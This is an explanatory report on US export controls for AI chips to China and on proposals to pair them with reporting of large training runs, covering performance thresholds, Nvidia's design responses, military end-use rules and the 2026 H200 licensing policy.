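# Chip export controls combined with reporting of large AI training runs

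## Why chip controls and training-run reports are proposed together

The United States limits which AI chips companies may sell to China, arguing mainly that the chips could be used in military and weapons programmes. According to Steinfeld's *Chips, China and Choke Points*, these limits barely existed less than a decade ago, but by 2025 they covered nearly all the most advanced chip technology going to China. Under a separate and much lighter policy, AI developers are asked to tell a government when they train a very large model. Some analysts want to combine the two by letting China buy or rent more computing power than an embargo would allow, in exchange for reports on large projects and limits on military use. They hope this would let governments see the dangerous uses and give China less reason to build its own chip industry.

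### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Most descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to draw images and researchers began using for neural networks around 2010. A neural network is, roughly, a very long list of adjustable numbers (its parameters) and a recipe for combining them with an input. In a training run, the computer feeds data through the network, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats, often for months. In inference, which comes after training, the parameters stay fixed and the model produces an output from an input that someone supplies, such as a question or an image.

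One training run takes vastly more computation than one inference, but people run inferences by the billion. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload. Training a leading model is hard to hide from a regulator because it ties up thousands of linked chips in large data centres that use a lot of power. Inference, including an army's use of a finished model, is easier to hide because a single copy of the model can run on a handful of chips almost anywhere.

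A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second, two units that are easy to confuse. They are related as distance is to speed, and an example shows why policy needs both. Sastry and colleagues use an outside estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP per second for Nvidia's H100 chip. Because chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data, the paper assumes 30% of peak, or about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At that speed, the run would take about 67 billion chip-seconds, which is more than 2,100 years on one H100 or about 78 days on 10,000 of them. At the paper's rental price of $5.60 per chip-hour, it would cost roughly $105 million.

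A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, five times as large, would take the same 10,000 chips about 13 months, or 50,000 chips 11 weeks. The number of chips someone has therefore limits how much they can train in a given time, but it doesn't show whether they trained anything, because the chips may have been running existing models for customers. Export rules are based on the speed of chips, and reporting rules on the total computation used in a training run. The US export rules measure speed by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The H100's TPP is 990 × 16, or 15,840.

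### Why governments reach for the chips

AI development also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, but governments find these hard to control. People can copy a dataset or a trained model, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one buyer can have. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power suits regulation because governments can detect large concentrations of it, restrict access to it and measure it, and because so few companies make the chips. By the same paper's estimate, data-centre AI chips were under 1% of all high-end chips made in 2022, so a rule can target them without covering phones and laptops.

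Almost every step of making AI chips is concentrated in a few companies. Nvidia designed over 90% of data-centre GPUs, according to the 2021–2023 figures in Sastry and colleagues. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. In 2020 it held about 90% of the contract manufacturing market for processes of 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung held the rest. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. These machines print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon.

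The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have made nearly all of this memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that the processor and memory must finally be joined on a thin silicon wiring layer, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Today's leading AI chips use TSMC's version of this advanced packaging.

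Memory and packaging were the main limits on AI chip production in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's supply of both that year, by value, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. Plenty of advanced processor capacity was serving other products. A country that learns to fabricate good processors therefore still needs memory and packaging to make AI chips.

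### How a US export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports of goods and technology with both civil and military uses. An exporter must check what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it, because any of these can make a licence necessary.

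An AI chip's performance determines whether it is on the control list. Whether its destination is restricted depends largely on Country Group D:5, which Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes as the countries under a US arms embargo. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) listed 23 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The chip rules treat Macau the same way. The restrictions also apply to purchases made outside China by a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

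BIS's Entity List controls exports based on who will receive them. It names companies and individuals, and sending them the items it specifies requires a licence. BIS can add names without first asking for public comment. An end-use control depends instead on how the item will be used. For example, BIS's November 2026 rule on rented computing requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that will give companies from China or the other embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power.

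The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China and Macau. Officials previously presumed they would refuse a licence unless the applicant persuaded them otherwise; they now weigh each application without that presumption, but may still refuse it. Under the revised policy, the buyer must run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on its own customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The applicant must also list remote users in China and several other places. BIS therefore already asks for some information about use as a condition of a licence, though it does not ask for reports on particular training runs.

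TSMC makes many of these chips in Taiwan, but the United States still claims authority over them. Its foreign direct product rule applies the EAR to a foreign-made item if the maker used American technology, software or equipment. Steinfeld counts eight versions of the rule, most of them from after 2018. These rules are a large part of why a US regulation can stop a non-American company from selling to China.

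Authority over a chip is less useful once the chip has been resold a few times. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and server makers are liable for a reseller's actions only if they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert the chips. Warning signs create a duty to inquire, and a seller may not protect itself by deliberately avoiding information. But there are many foreign resellers, and tracking every chip through them would require access to company records, and perhaps inspections, in many countries.

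### What each policy misses

Chip controls limit the target's computing capacity, which makes its large projects slower and more expensive whether or not anyone knows what those projects are. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that US controls are blanket controls, applying whatever the buyer intends, because officials cannot reliably learn who holds a chip after export or what it is computing. A hospital therefore faces the same rule as a weapons laboratory. Developers also learn to do more with less computation, so officials who want to keep a given capability out of reach have to restrict weaker and weaker chips. The controls also give foreign manufacturers a motive to remove American parts from their products.

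Evading the controls is also cheap. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors and then shipped them to China. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes days to create, while investigators may need years to get it onto the Entity List. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that chip controls work only if someone can verify how chips are used after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and block access to equivalent computing power in the cloud. It adds that the controls themselves provide no way to do this.

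Reporting tells a government about training runs but does not by itself stop them. The best-known example is President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required US companies to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Before the order, officials usually learned of a new model when the public did. But a reporting law binds only developers the government can enforce it against, and a military programme would have strong reasons not to report. The reported amount of compute is also a weak guide to danger. Sastry and colleagues consider training compute a good rough proxy for the risk of general-purpose models but a poor one for some narrow systems. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human could, took under 10²³ operations to train. A training report also reveals little about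 later inference, and a central file on every frontier project would be an attractive target for spies.

The two are proposed together because chip controls give Washington leverage to obtain the reports. It cannot order a Chinese laboratory to report its training runs, but it can make the sale or rental of American chips conditional on a report. The information could then help officials aim the controls at particular users, reducing the need to restrict everyone.

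CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a technical version. Security hardware on the chip would let a developer prove how much computation a run used without handing over its code or data, and an expiring operating licence would let the manufacturer or a regulator switch off a chip whose owner refused to take part. To encourage chipmakers to build this, the US government could promise them looser export terms for lower-risk customers in China. CNAS warned that existing security features would need years of hardening to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also recommends combining measures. It proposes adding compute thresholds, limits on access to finished models and checks on cloud customers to export controls, on the theory that getting around all of them at once is harder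 than getting around one.

### Three claims to test

The pairing depends on three claims about the world, which evidence could support or undermine:

1. Reports on large training runs can reveal military AI.
2. Duties tied to use can replace part of an embargo.
3. A lighter embargo slows domestic substitution, the replacement of imported technology by a country's own products.

Whether reports can reveal military AI depends on how much computation military systems need. If training a useful targeting or drone-control model takes far less computation than the reporting threshold, or if an army can adapt a model that somebody else trained, the reports will mostly cover chatbots rather than military systems. Sastry and colleagues list specialised military AI among the small-scale uses that probably need other tools.

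Duties tied to use are only as effective as the checks that enforce them, and use is the hardest thing to check. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections and signal-delay tests of a chip's location as highly effective. They rate auditing what cloud companies supply to their customers as medium, and comparing a buyer's declared purpose with its known business as low. They add, reasonably, that a check can be worth having even if it only makes cheating more expensive.

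The link between embargo and substitution is the most disputed of the three. Steinfeld argues that the controls push the Chinese government and Chinese firms to invest in their own technology. Others, whom Sastry and colleagues cite, reply that China was working towards independence long before October 2022, in which case selling it more chips may change little. The US also restricts chipmaking tools. Withholding chips creates customers for Chinese manufacturers, but withholding tools makes it harder for them to supply those customers. A lighter embargo could therefore speed substitution up or slow it down, depending on whether the US eases the restrictions on tools or on chips.

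If reports of large training runs miss military work and nobody can check how the chips are used, a lighter embargo would give China more computing power in exchange for little information. If China would build its own chips regardless, combining the two policies might still improve visibility into training runs, but one of the main arguments for it would no longer hold.

The members of Congress behind the Chip Security Act support tighter denial, and their bill would make companies verify that exported AI chips stay in authorised places. Avellar and Grunewald also support it, calling chip controls indispensable and arguing for better enforcement. Conditional access has advocates at CNAS, where Janet Egan, writing with Lennart Heim, has also argued that America should rent chips to China rather than sell them. Freer sales appeal to chipmakers with revenue at stake and, within limits, to the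 Trump administration. Jeffrey Kessler, its under secretary for export controls, said in a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) that selling the H200 to China under conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

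## Controls set by chip performance and destination

A blanket control applies whatever a buyer plans to do, but officials must still define which chips require a licence. The United States uses two numbers to do this, total processing performance and performance density, which anyone can calculate from a chip's datasheet and the area of its silicon. The thresholds are listed under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 3A090 in the control list. BIS has rewritten or added to the chip rules several times since 2022, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips that only just complied with them.

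### How to score a chip

In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defined total processing performance as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each of these operations multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the datasheet. Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels this out. For example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a score of 4,800. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. Manufacturers also quote a higher speed for "sparse" matrices, where the chip skips zeros, but exporters must use the ordinary, dense figure.

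Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Its applicable area, in square millimetres, includes only logic silicon with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced manufacturing processes. A designer therefore can't lower the density by adding silicon with older, planar transistors.

The 2023 rule combined the two numbers as follows:

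| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Exporters needed a licence to send a data-centre chip in 3A090.a to China, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. They could send a data-centre chip in 3A090.b under a licence exception if they notified BIS before the first shipment and it did not object within 25 days. The exception did not cover military buyers or uses. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt from 3A090 if their TPP was below 4,800.

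Here is the calculation for three Nvidia chips, using published or widely reported specifications:

| Chip | Trillion operations per second at 16 bits | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 990 | 15,840 | 814 | 19.5 | 3,350 | 3A090.a |
| H200 | 990 | 15,840 | 814 | 19.5 | 4,800 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4,000 | neither |

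The H100 and H200 each have more than three times the TPP of the 4,800 threshold. They have the same arithmetic speed and differ mainly in memory, which neither formula measures. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) provides a check on the TPP figure by citing a TechCrunch estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s or H200s, or about 16,000 TPP each.

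The H20's total processing performance is 2,368, just over 1% below the 2,400 threshold. A performance density of 3.2 would still put it in 3A090.b, but its density is 2.9. Nvidia designed the chip for China after BIS published these thresholds and deliberately kept it below them.

### From interconnect speed to performance density

The original rule of October 2022 had no density test. It covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on much the same speed measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, then its standard data-centre chip, only just met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and an interconnect speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The interconnect condition made sense because a large training run splits one model across thousands of chips that constantly swap results, and chips with slow links spend much of their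 time waiting.

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule by citing China's military modernisation and its strategy of military-civil fusion, under which the armed forces draw on civilian companies and technology. If a commercial laboratory's chips may be put to military use, it is hard to predict their use from the buyer's identity, and a rule based on the chip alone begins to look reasonable.

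Nvidia responded with the A800 and then the H800. These chips kept nearly all the AI arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100, but their interconnects ran at 400 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could sell them in China without a licence. They could still be used for large training runs. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

BIS concluded that chips below the 2022 thresholds could offer "nearly comparable" training capability, and in October 2023 it dropped the interconnect condition. The speed threshold now applied by itself, so the controls immediately covered the A800 and H800. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes performance density as the replacement for the interconnect condition. The density test was meant to prevent another workaround, in which buyers get the same total computing power from more, smaller chips.

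If an H100 were split into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold, but 3A090.a would still cover them because their density would remain 19.5. Splitting it into ten chips with a TPP of 1,584 each would avoid the control, but the buyer would then have to link ten times as many chips. The other way to avoid it is to use more silicon for each unit of speed, which makes computing power more expensive. The H20 does this by using the full-size H100 die with much of the arithmetic capacity disabled.

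The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to more countries, bringing the total to 43 by Mondaq's count. BIS had seen reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad, and it was worried about diversion through third countries. Outside the arms-embargoed group and Macau, however, BIS generally presumed it would approve applications, so the requirement served mainly to let it review sales. Chinese-owned companies faced the stricter treatment wherever they were, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance that May that sales to them still need a licence.

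### Memory, country caps and model weights

When finished chips became harder to import, a Chinese company could still design its own processor and buy the high-bandwidth memory from abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* closed off that option in December 2024 by adding the memory to the control list as 3A090.c. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security BIS Issues Concurrent Rules* interprets the change as an attempt to prevent loopholes.

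The new test divides a memory stack's bandwidth by its area. The threshold of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre was low enough to cover all the high-bandwidth memory then in production, but the test applied only to memory sold separately. When a manufacturer had already packaged the memory with a processor, the processor's own score determined whether the export was restricted. Nvidia could therefore keep selling China the H20, which has 96 gigabytes of the same kind of memory that a Chinese chipmaker could no longer import on its own.

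A performance threshold is also hard to enforce at the factory, because a foundry makes dies to someone else's design and may not know how fast the finished product will be. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave foundries and packaging companies extra procedures for working out whether they could ship a chip.

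The Biden administration published the far more ambitious AI Diffusion Rule the same week in January 2025. It created a worldwide licence requirement and sorted countries into three tiers. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), companies could send chips without individual authorisation to 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. For most other countries, BIS would presume approval up to a national cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS would presume denial for more sensitive countries, including China.

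An exception for small orders allowed each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. Trusted data-centre operators could get a general authorisation to build abroad, but had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries. The earlier rules assessed chips one at a time, so a country outside the restricted groups could import any number of them. The new rules addressed this gap, but also imposed import quotas on countries friendly to the United States, such as India and Poland.

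The same rule put finished AI models on the control list. In the new entry 4E091, the Bureau of Industry and Security covered the weights, or learned parameters, of advanced models, except those whose weights anyone could download. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations of training compute, the figure that Executive Order 14110 had used for reporting. Unusually for an export control, it depended on the size of a training run, so an exporter would have needed to know how much computation went into a model before sending it abroad. Nobody ever had to apply the control, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The administration rescinded the rule in November 2026, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports.

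### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, even though the chip was below the thresholds in 3A090. BIS can impose such a requirement by sending a company a letter saying that a particular export carries an unacceptable risk. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip matching the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth, and that officials feared the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The company warned of a charge of about $5.5 billion and eventually took a $4.5 billion charge. RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026) links the $5.5 billion figure to the controls.

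The government reversed itself in July and agreed to grant licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. He also argued that selling Chinese developers a weaker chip would keep them using American technology.

The thresholds in 3A090 did not change during this episode. One advantage of a performance threshold is that a company can calculate whether a product will be controlled before designing it. Nvidia had done this, but for reasons that included trade in magnets, its product still became unsaleable and then saleable again within about three months.

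### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, the reported reasoning was that selling an older generation while withholding newer ones could slow China's push for independence without giving up the American lead.

The rule that followed, in the Federal Register (2026) of 15 January, moved chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review if their TPP is under 21,000 and their total memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, with a TPP of 15,840 and a bandwidth of 4,800, is under both limits, as is the older H100. AMD's MI325X, the rule's other example, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, so officials seem to have set the limits to fit existing products. Nvidia's next-generation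 B200 exceeds both limits by a wide margin. According to the rule's summary, a chip must also have been commercially available in the United States when the rule came out.

To get the more favourable review, the applicant has to meet nine conditions:

1. The applicant tells BIS how many units it has shipped to US customers, gives the chip's main specifications and explains any changes since launch.
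2. It shows that US supply is sufficient. The exports may not delay any US order for its advanced chips, or take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for US users.
3. It shows that the total TPP exported to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers for use in the United States, counted from the first commercial US shipment to the date of the application.
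4. It confirms that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence uses or users, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No party on the Entity List may take part in the deal, and none of these prohibited users may get remote access.
5. It obtains a description of the buyer's KYC procedures and submits it to BIS.
6. It lists any intended cloud users located or headquartered in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela.
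7. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant verifies that model weights trained on the chips will not go to users missing from the licence, or to anyone without BIS's authorisation. Prohibited parties may not get remote access to algorithms trained on them either.
8. It describes the physical security at the buyer's site.
9. It arranges for an independent laboratory, based in the United States and with no stake in the deal, to test every shipment there before export. The laboratory may test a sample that it picks from each batch.

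The more favourable review applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and shipping it directly to China would still face a presumption of denial. Each chip therefore has to pass through the United States, where the government collects a 25% import duty and the laboratory tests it.

The rule's preamble applies the 50% cap to the quantity of product shipped, while the regulation itself applies it to total TPP. The two measures are equivalent for identical chips. The cap applies separately to each product and counts all past US sales, so a popular older chip has a large allowance. A chip made only for China would have no US sales and therefore no allowance, so a new chip like the A800 or H800 would not get the easier review.

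Conditions 4 to 7 depend on what the buyer does after delivery, which the laboratory can't test. Read literally, condition 7 would forbid Chinese cloud companies to publish a model trained on the licensed chips, because the text contains no exception for open release. Companies such as Alibaba routinely publish model weights for anyone to download.

### Licences and shipments since January

Nvidia reported its first licence, for a small number of H200s, on 25 February 2026. The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports* quotes Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, as saying the licence had not yet produced any revenue. In March, Nvidia announced that it had purchase orders and was restarting production for China. The US government later cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according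 to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*, citing Reuters. Nvidia had not delivered any chips by then.

In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. On 17 November, Kress told investors that the company had stopped shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that she gave no reason, and that the US government never agreed to sales of the newer Blackwell chips.

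It is unclear how many H200s China has. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) relays Reuters reports that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. If the quarter's $2.4 billion had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the usual price. Nvidia may have booked many of the sales in other quarters, or the figure may be wrong.

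The licensed quantities are enough for large training runs. At 30% of peak speed, 75,000 H200s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about seven weeks, and none of the nine conditions would require the buyer to report the run to anyone.

### What a performance threshold catches and misses

These controls don't rely on the buyer's honesty, which is their main strength. A front company for a weapons laboratory can invent a business plan, but a testing laboratory can still measure the chip's TPP before export. The controls can also restrict chips that might be put to military use later, such as those in a commercial cluster that the army takes over in five years.

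Because the thresholds ignore a chip's purpose, they also cover a lot of harmless hardware. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,300, so the October 2023 rule required exporters to notify BIS before shipping it to China. Nvidia then made a Chinese version, the 4090D, with a TPP of about 4,700. The 11% reduction probably didn't make anyone safer. The problem grows as ordinary chips get faster and the threshold stays fixed. BIS anticipated this when it exempted slower chips that aren't marketed for data centres, but the exemption covers only chips with a TPP below 4,800.

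The controls also have a commercial cost. During the consultation on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American companies. BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls and meant to keep its own as focused as possible. It was less willing to give companies time to adjust, pointing out that delaying the rule by six months would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and equipment.

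TPP also measures only arithmetic, whereas many AI tasks depend more on memory. A chip with a low TPP can therefore still be very good at inference, which means running a trained model. A language model writes text one small piece at a time, and for each piece the chip must read essentially all the parameters of a conventional model from memory. If those parameters take up 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read them in about 21 milliseconds and an H20 in 17.5. For a single user, the H20 is thus about 20% faster, despite having less than a sixth of the H100's TPP. This advantage shrinks or disappears when a chip serves many users at once, because it can then reuse each parameter it reads, and arithmetic becomes the limit again.

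Critics of H20 sales argued that inference has become part of training, so the sales matter even if, as defenders could say, the controls were mainly about training. To teach a model to reason, developers now have it write many attempted solutions to a problem, grade them automatically and adjust its parameters to make successful solutions more likely. Writing the solutions is inference, and it can take longer than adjusting the parameters. Developers also use existing models to generate training data for new ones. A laboratory could do this inference on H20s and save its faster chips for updating the parameters.

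I find this argument persuasive as far as it goes, though it doesn't make the H20 a substitute for an H100.

Initial training on large bodies of text, which processes many words at once, still depends heavily on arithmetic speed. The January 2026 rule does limit memory bandwidth, but the limit is high enough to admit the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's TPP and 20% more memory bandwidth.

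## Obligations that depend on military use

Alongside the performance thresholds, US law has rules that require a licence only when an exporter knows certain things about the buyer or its plans. If the thresholds were relaxed, the US would have to rely on rules like these to keep chips out of military programmes.

### How a use-based duty works

An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its product is going to a use or user that BIS defines as forbidden. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) explains that knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability" as well as certainty. BIS can infer that awareness when someone consciously disregards the facts or deliberately avoids learning them.

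An exporter selling servers to a firm that says it makes film effects may accept that description without investigating if nothing looks odd. BIS publishes lists of warning signs, or red flags, and an exporter who sees one can no longer do this. Red flags include a customer who won't discuss the end use, a product that doesn't suit the customer's business, and a freight company named as the final destination. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that BIS guidance of May 2025 also drew chip exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts.

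An exporter that sees a red flag must ask questions to resolve it. If the answers don't resolve it, the exporter must hold the shipment or apply for a licence. The exporter may not "self-blind", for instance by telling salespeople to stop customers from mentioning the end use.

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also take away a company's right to export, which would probably hurt a large server maker more than the fine.

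BIS can affect what exporters "know" by publishing guidance. In May 2025 it warned that the makers of certain Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, had very probably needed a US licence to design and produce them. Using an item made or exported in violation of the EAR can itself be a violation, so a data centre running these chips could no longer claim it had no reason to worry. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* (2025) notes that such guidance is not regulation but gives exporters knowledge that can trigger a licence requirement. BIS went further in its November 2026 remote-access rule, under which a data centre's failure to answer a supplier's questions creates a presumption that the supplier knows of a violation.

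### Military end uses and users: section 744.21

The broadest military provision is section 744.21, BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*. Military end use includes putting an item into a weapon or other military equipment, or using it to help develop, produce, operate or repair that equipment. Training a missile's guidance model could therefore count, even if the chips never leave the data centre.

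Military end users include the armed forces, the national police, government intelligence bodies and any company whose work is meant to support a military end use. A sale to one of them can require a licence even for a civilian purpose, such as keeping records in an army hospital.

The licence requirement in section 744.21 covers everything subject to the EAR for Russia and Belarus, but for China it covers only items on a special list, mostly lower-grade goods that exporters could otherwise ship freely. Advanced AI chips already need a licence for China, so section 744.21 matters mainly when BIS reviews the application. BIS presumes denial if the item is going to a military end use or user, whichever rule made the licence necessary. An H200 sale that would get case-by-case review with a civilian buyer therefore faces a presumption of denial if the buyer is the army.

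A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which companies to put on BIS's Military End-User List. The list isn't exhaustive for buyers inside China, so an exporter must still judge for itself whether an unlisted company there is a military end user. For Chinese military users in other countries, the exporter can rely on the list.

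Mondaq's *Significant New U.S. Person And Other Export Controls Proposed* describes a July 2024 BIS proposal to require a licence for any item subject to the EAR going to a Chinese military end user, even for civilian purposes. In the December 2024 text of section 744.21, the licence requirement for China still covered only a shorter list of items.

### Military intelligence: section 744.22

Section 744.22, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, covers fewer users but far more goods. Exporters need a licence for any item subject to the EAR if they know that a Chinese military-intelligence organisation will use it, even in part. BIS again presumes that it will deny the licence.

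BIS names only one Chinese organisation there, the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department, but the definition covers any intelligence or reconnaissance unit of the armed services. The same restrictions apply to Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and a few countries under stricter US embargoes, such as Iran and North Korea. This list is shorter than Country Group D:5, which also includes countries such as Libya and Somalia.

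### Supercomputers: section 744.23

The licence requirement in Section 744.23 depends on how items will be used, but the use need not be military. Exporters need a licence for specified chips and computers if they know that the items will go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion at 32 bits, and occupies no more than 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high.

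At Nvidia's published peak speeds, about 1,500 H100s would reach the 64-bit limit and about 4,500 H20s would reach the 32-bit limit. The provision can therefore cover a large cluster of chips that each fall below the thresholds in 3A090. The exporter also doesn't have to find out what the supercomputer is for, because it needs a licence whether the machine will forecast the weather or simulate warheads.

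In October 2023, BIS added a requirement for advanced chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. National Law Review points out that the rule did not expressly cover renting out computing power. In November 2026, BIS announced that the rule did cover such rentals if the Chinese company was the only or main remote user, with more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. BIS said this had been true since 2023, and according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS told companies in violation that they should report themselves.

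### Support by Americans: section 744.6

Section 744.6 controls what people do, so it can apply when no American product is involved. It covers "US persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) extended an existing ban on helping weapons programmes to cover help for foreign military intelligence, and made clear that the goods involved need not be subject to the EAR. An American engineer would therefore need a licence to tune a cluster of entirely foreign chips for the Intelligence Bureau.

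BIS later applied the same idea to chipmaking in its October 2022 rule, which restricted Americans from supporting advanced chip factories in China. Steinfeld reports that within days US equipment suppliers had stopped installing machines and withdrawn their workers. Few other controls take effect so quickly. This one did because employees who face personal liability have a strong reason to leave. But BIS had specified a type of factory, and the suppliers' staff were already working inside. An American who works remotely on a Chinese client's software may know much less about its purpose.

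### The Entity List

With the Entity List, BIS investigates companies, and exporters only have to check whether a buyer is on the list. A listing can cover all of a company's business, civilian or military. Steinfeld traces a change in how BIS has used the list. In 2016, BIS added the telecoms company ZTE for re-exporting goods to Iran. In December 2020, it added SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, over concern that advanced chips would help China's military. BIS said it would presumptively deny licences for equipment needed only to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, so SMIC could still seek equipment for older processes on easier terms.

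A listing doesn't automatically cover a company's subsidiaries. In September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which would extend the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50% or more. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that BIS would add the stakes together, so 30% held by one listed company and 20% by another would be enough. Control without ownership, such as a majority of board seats, would not automatically trigger the restrictions.

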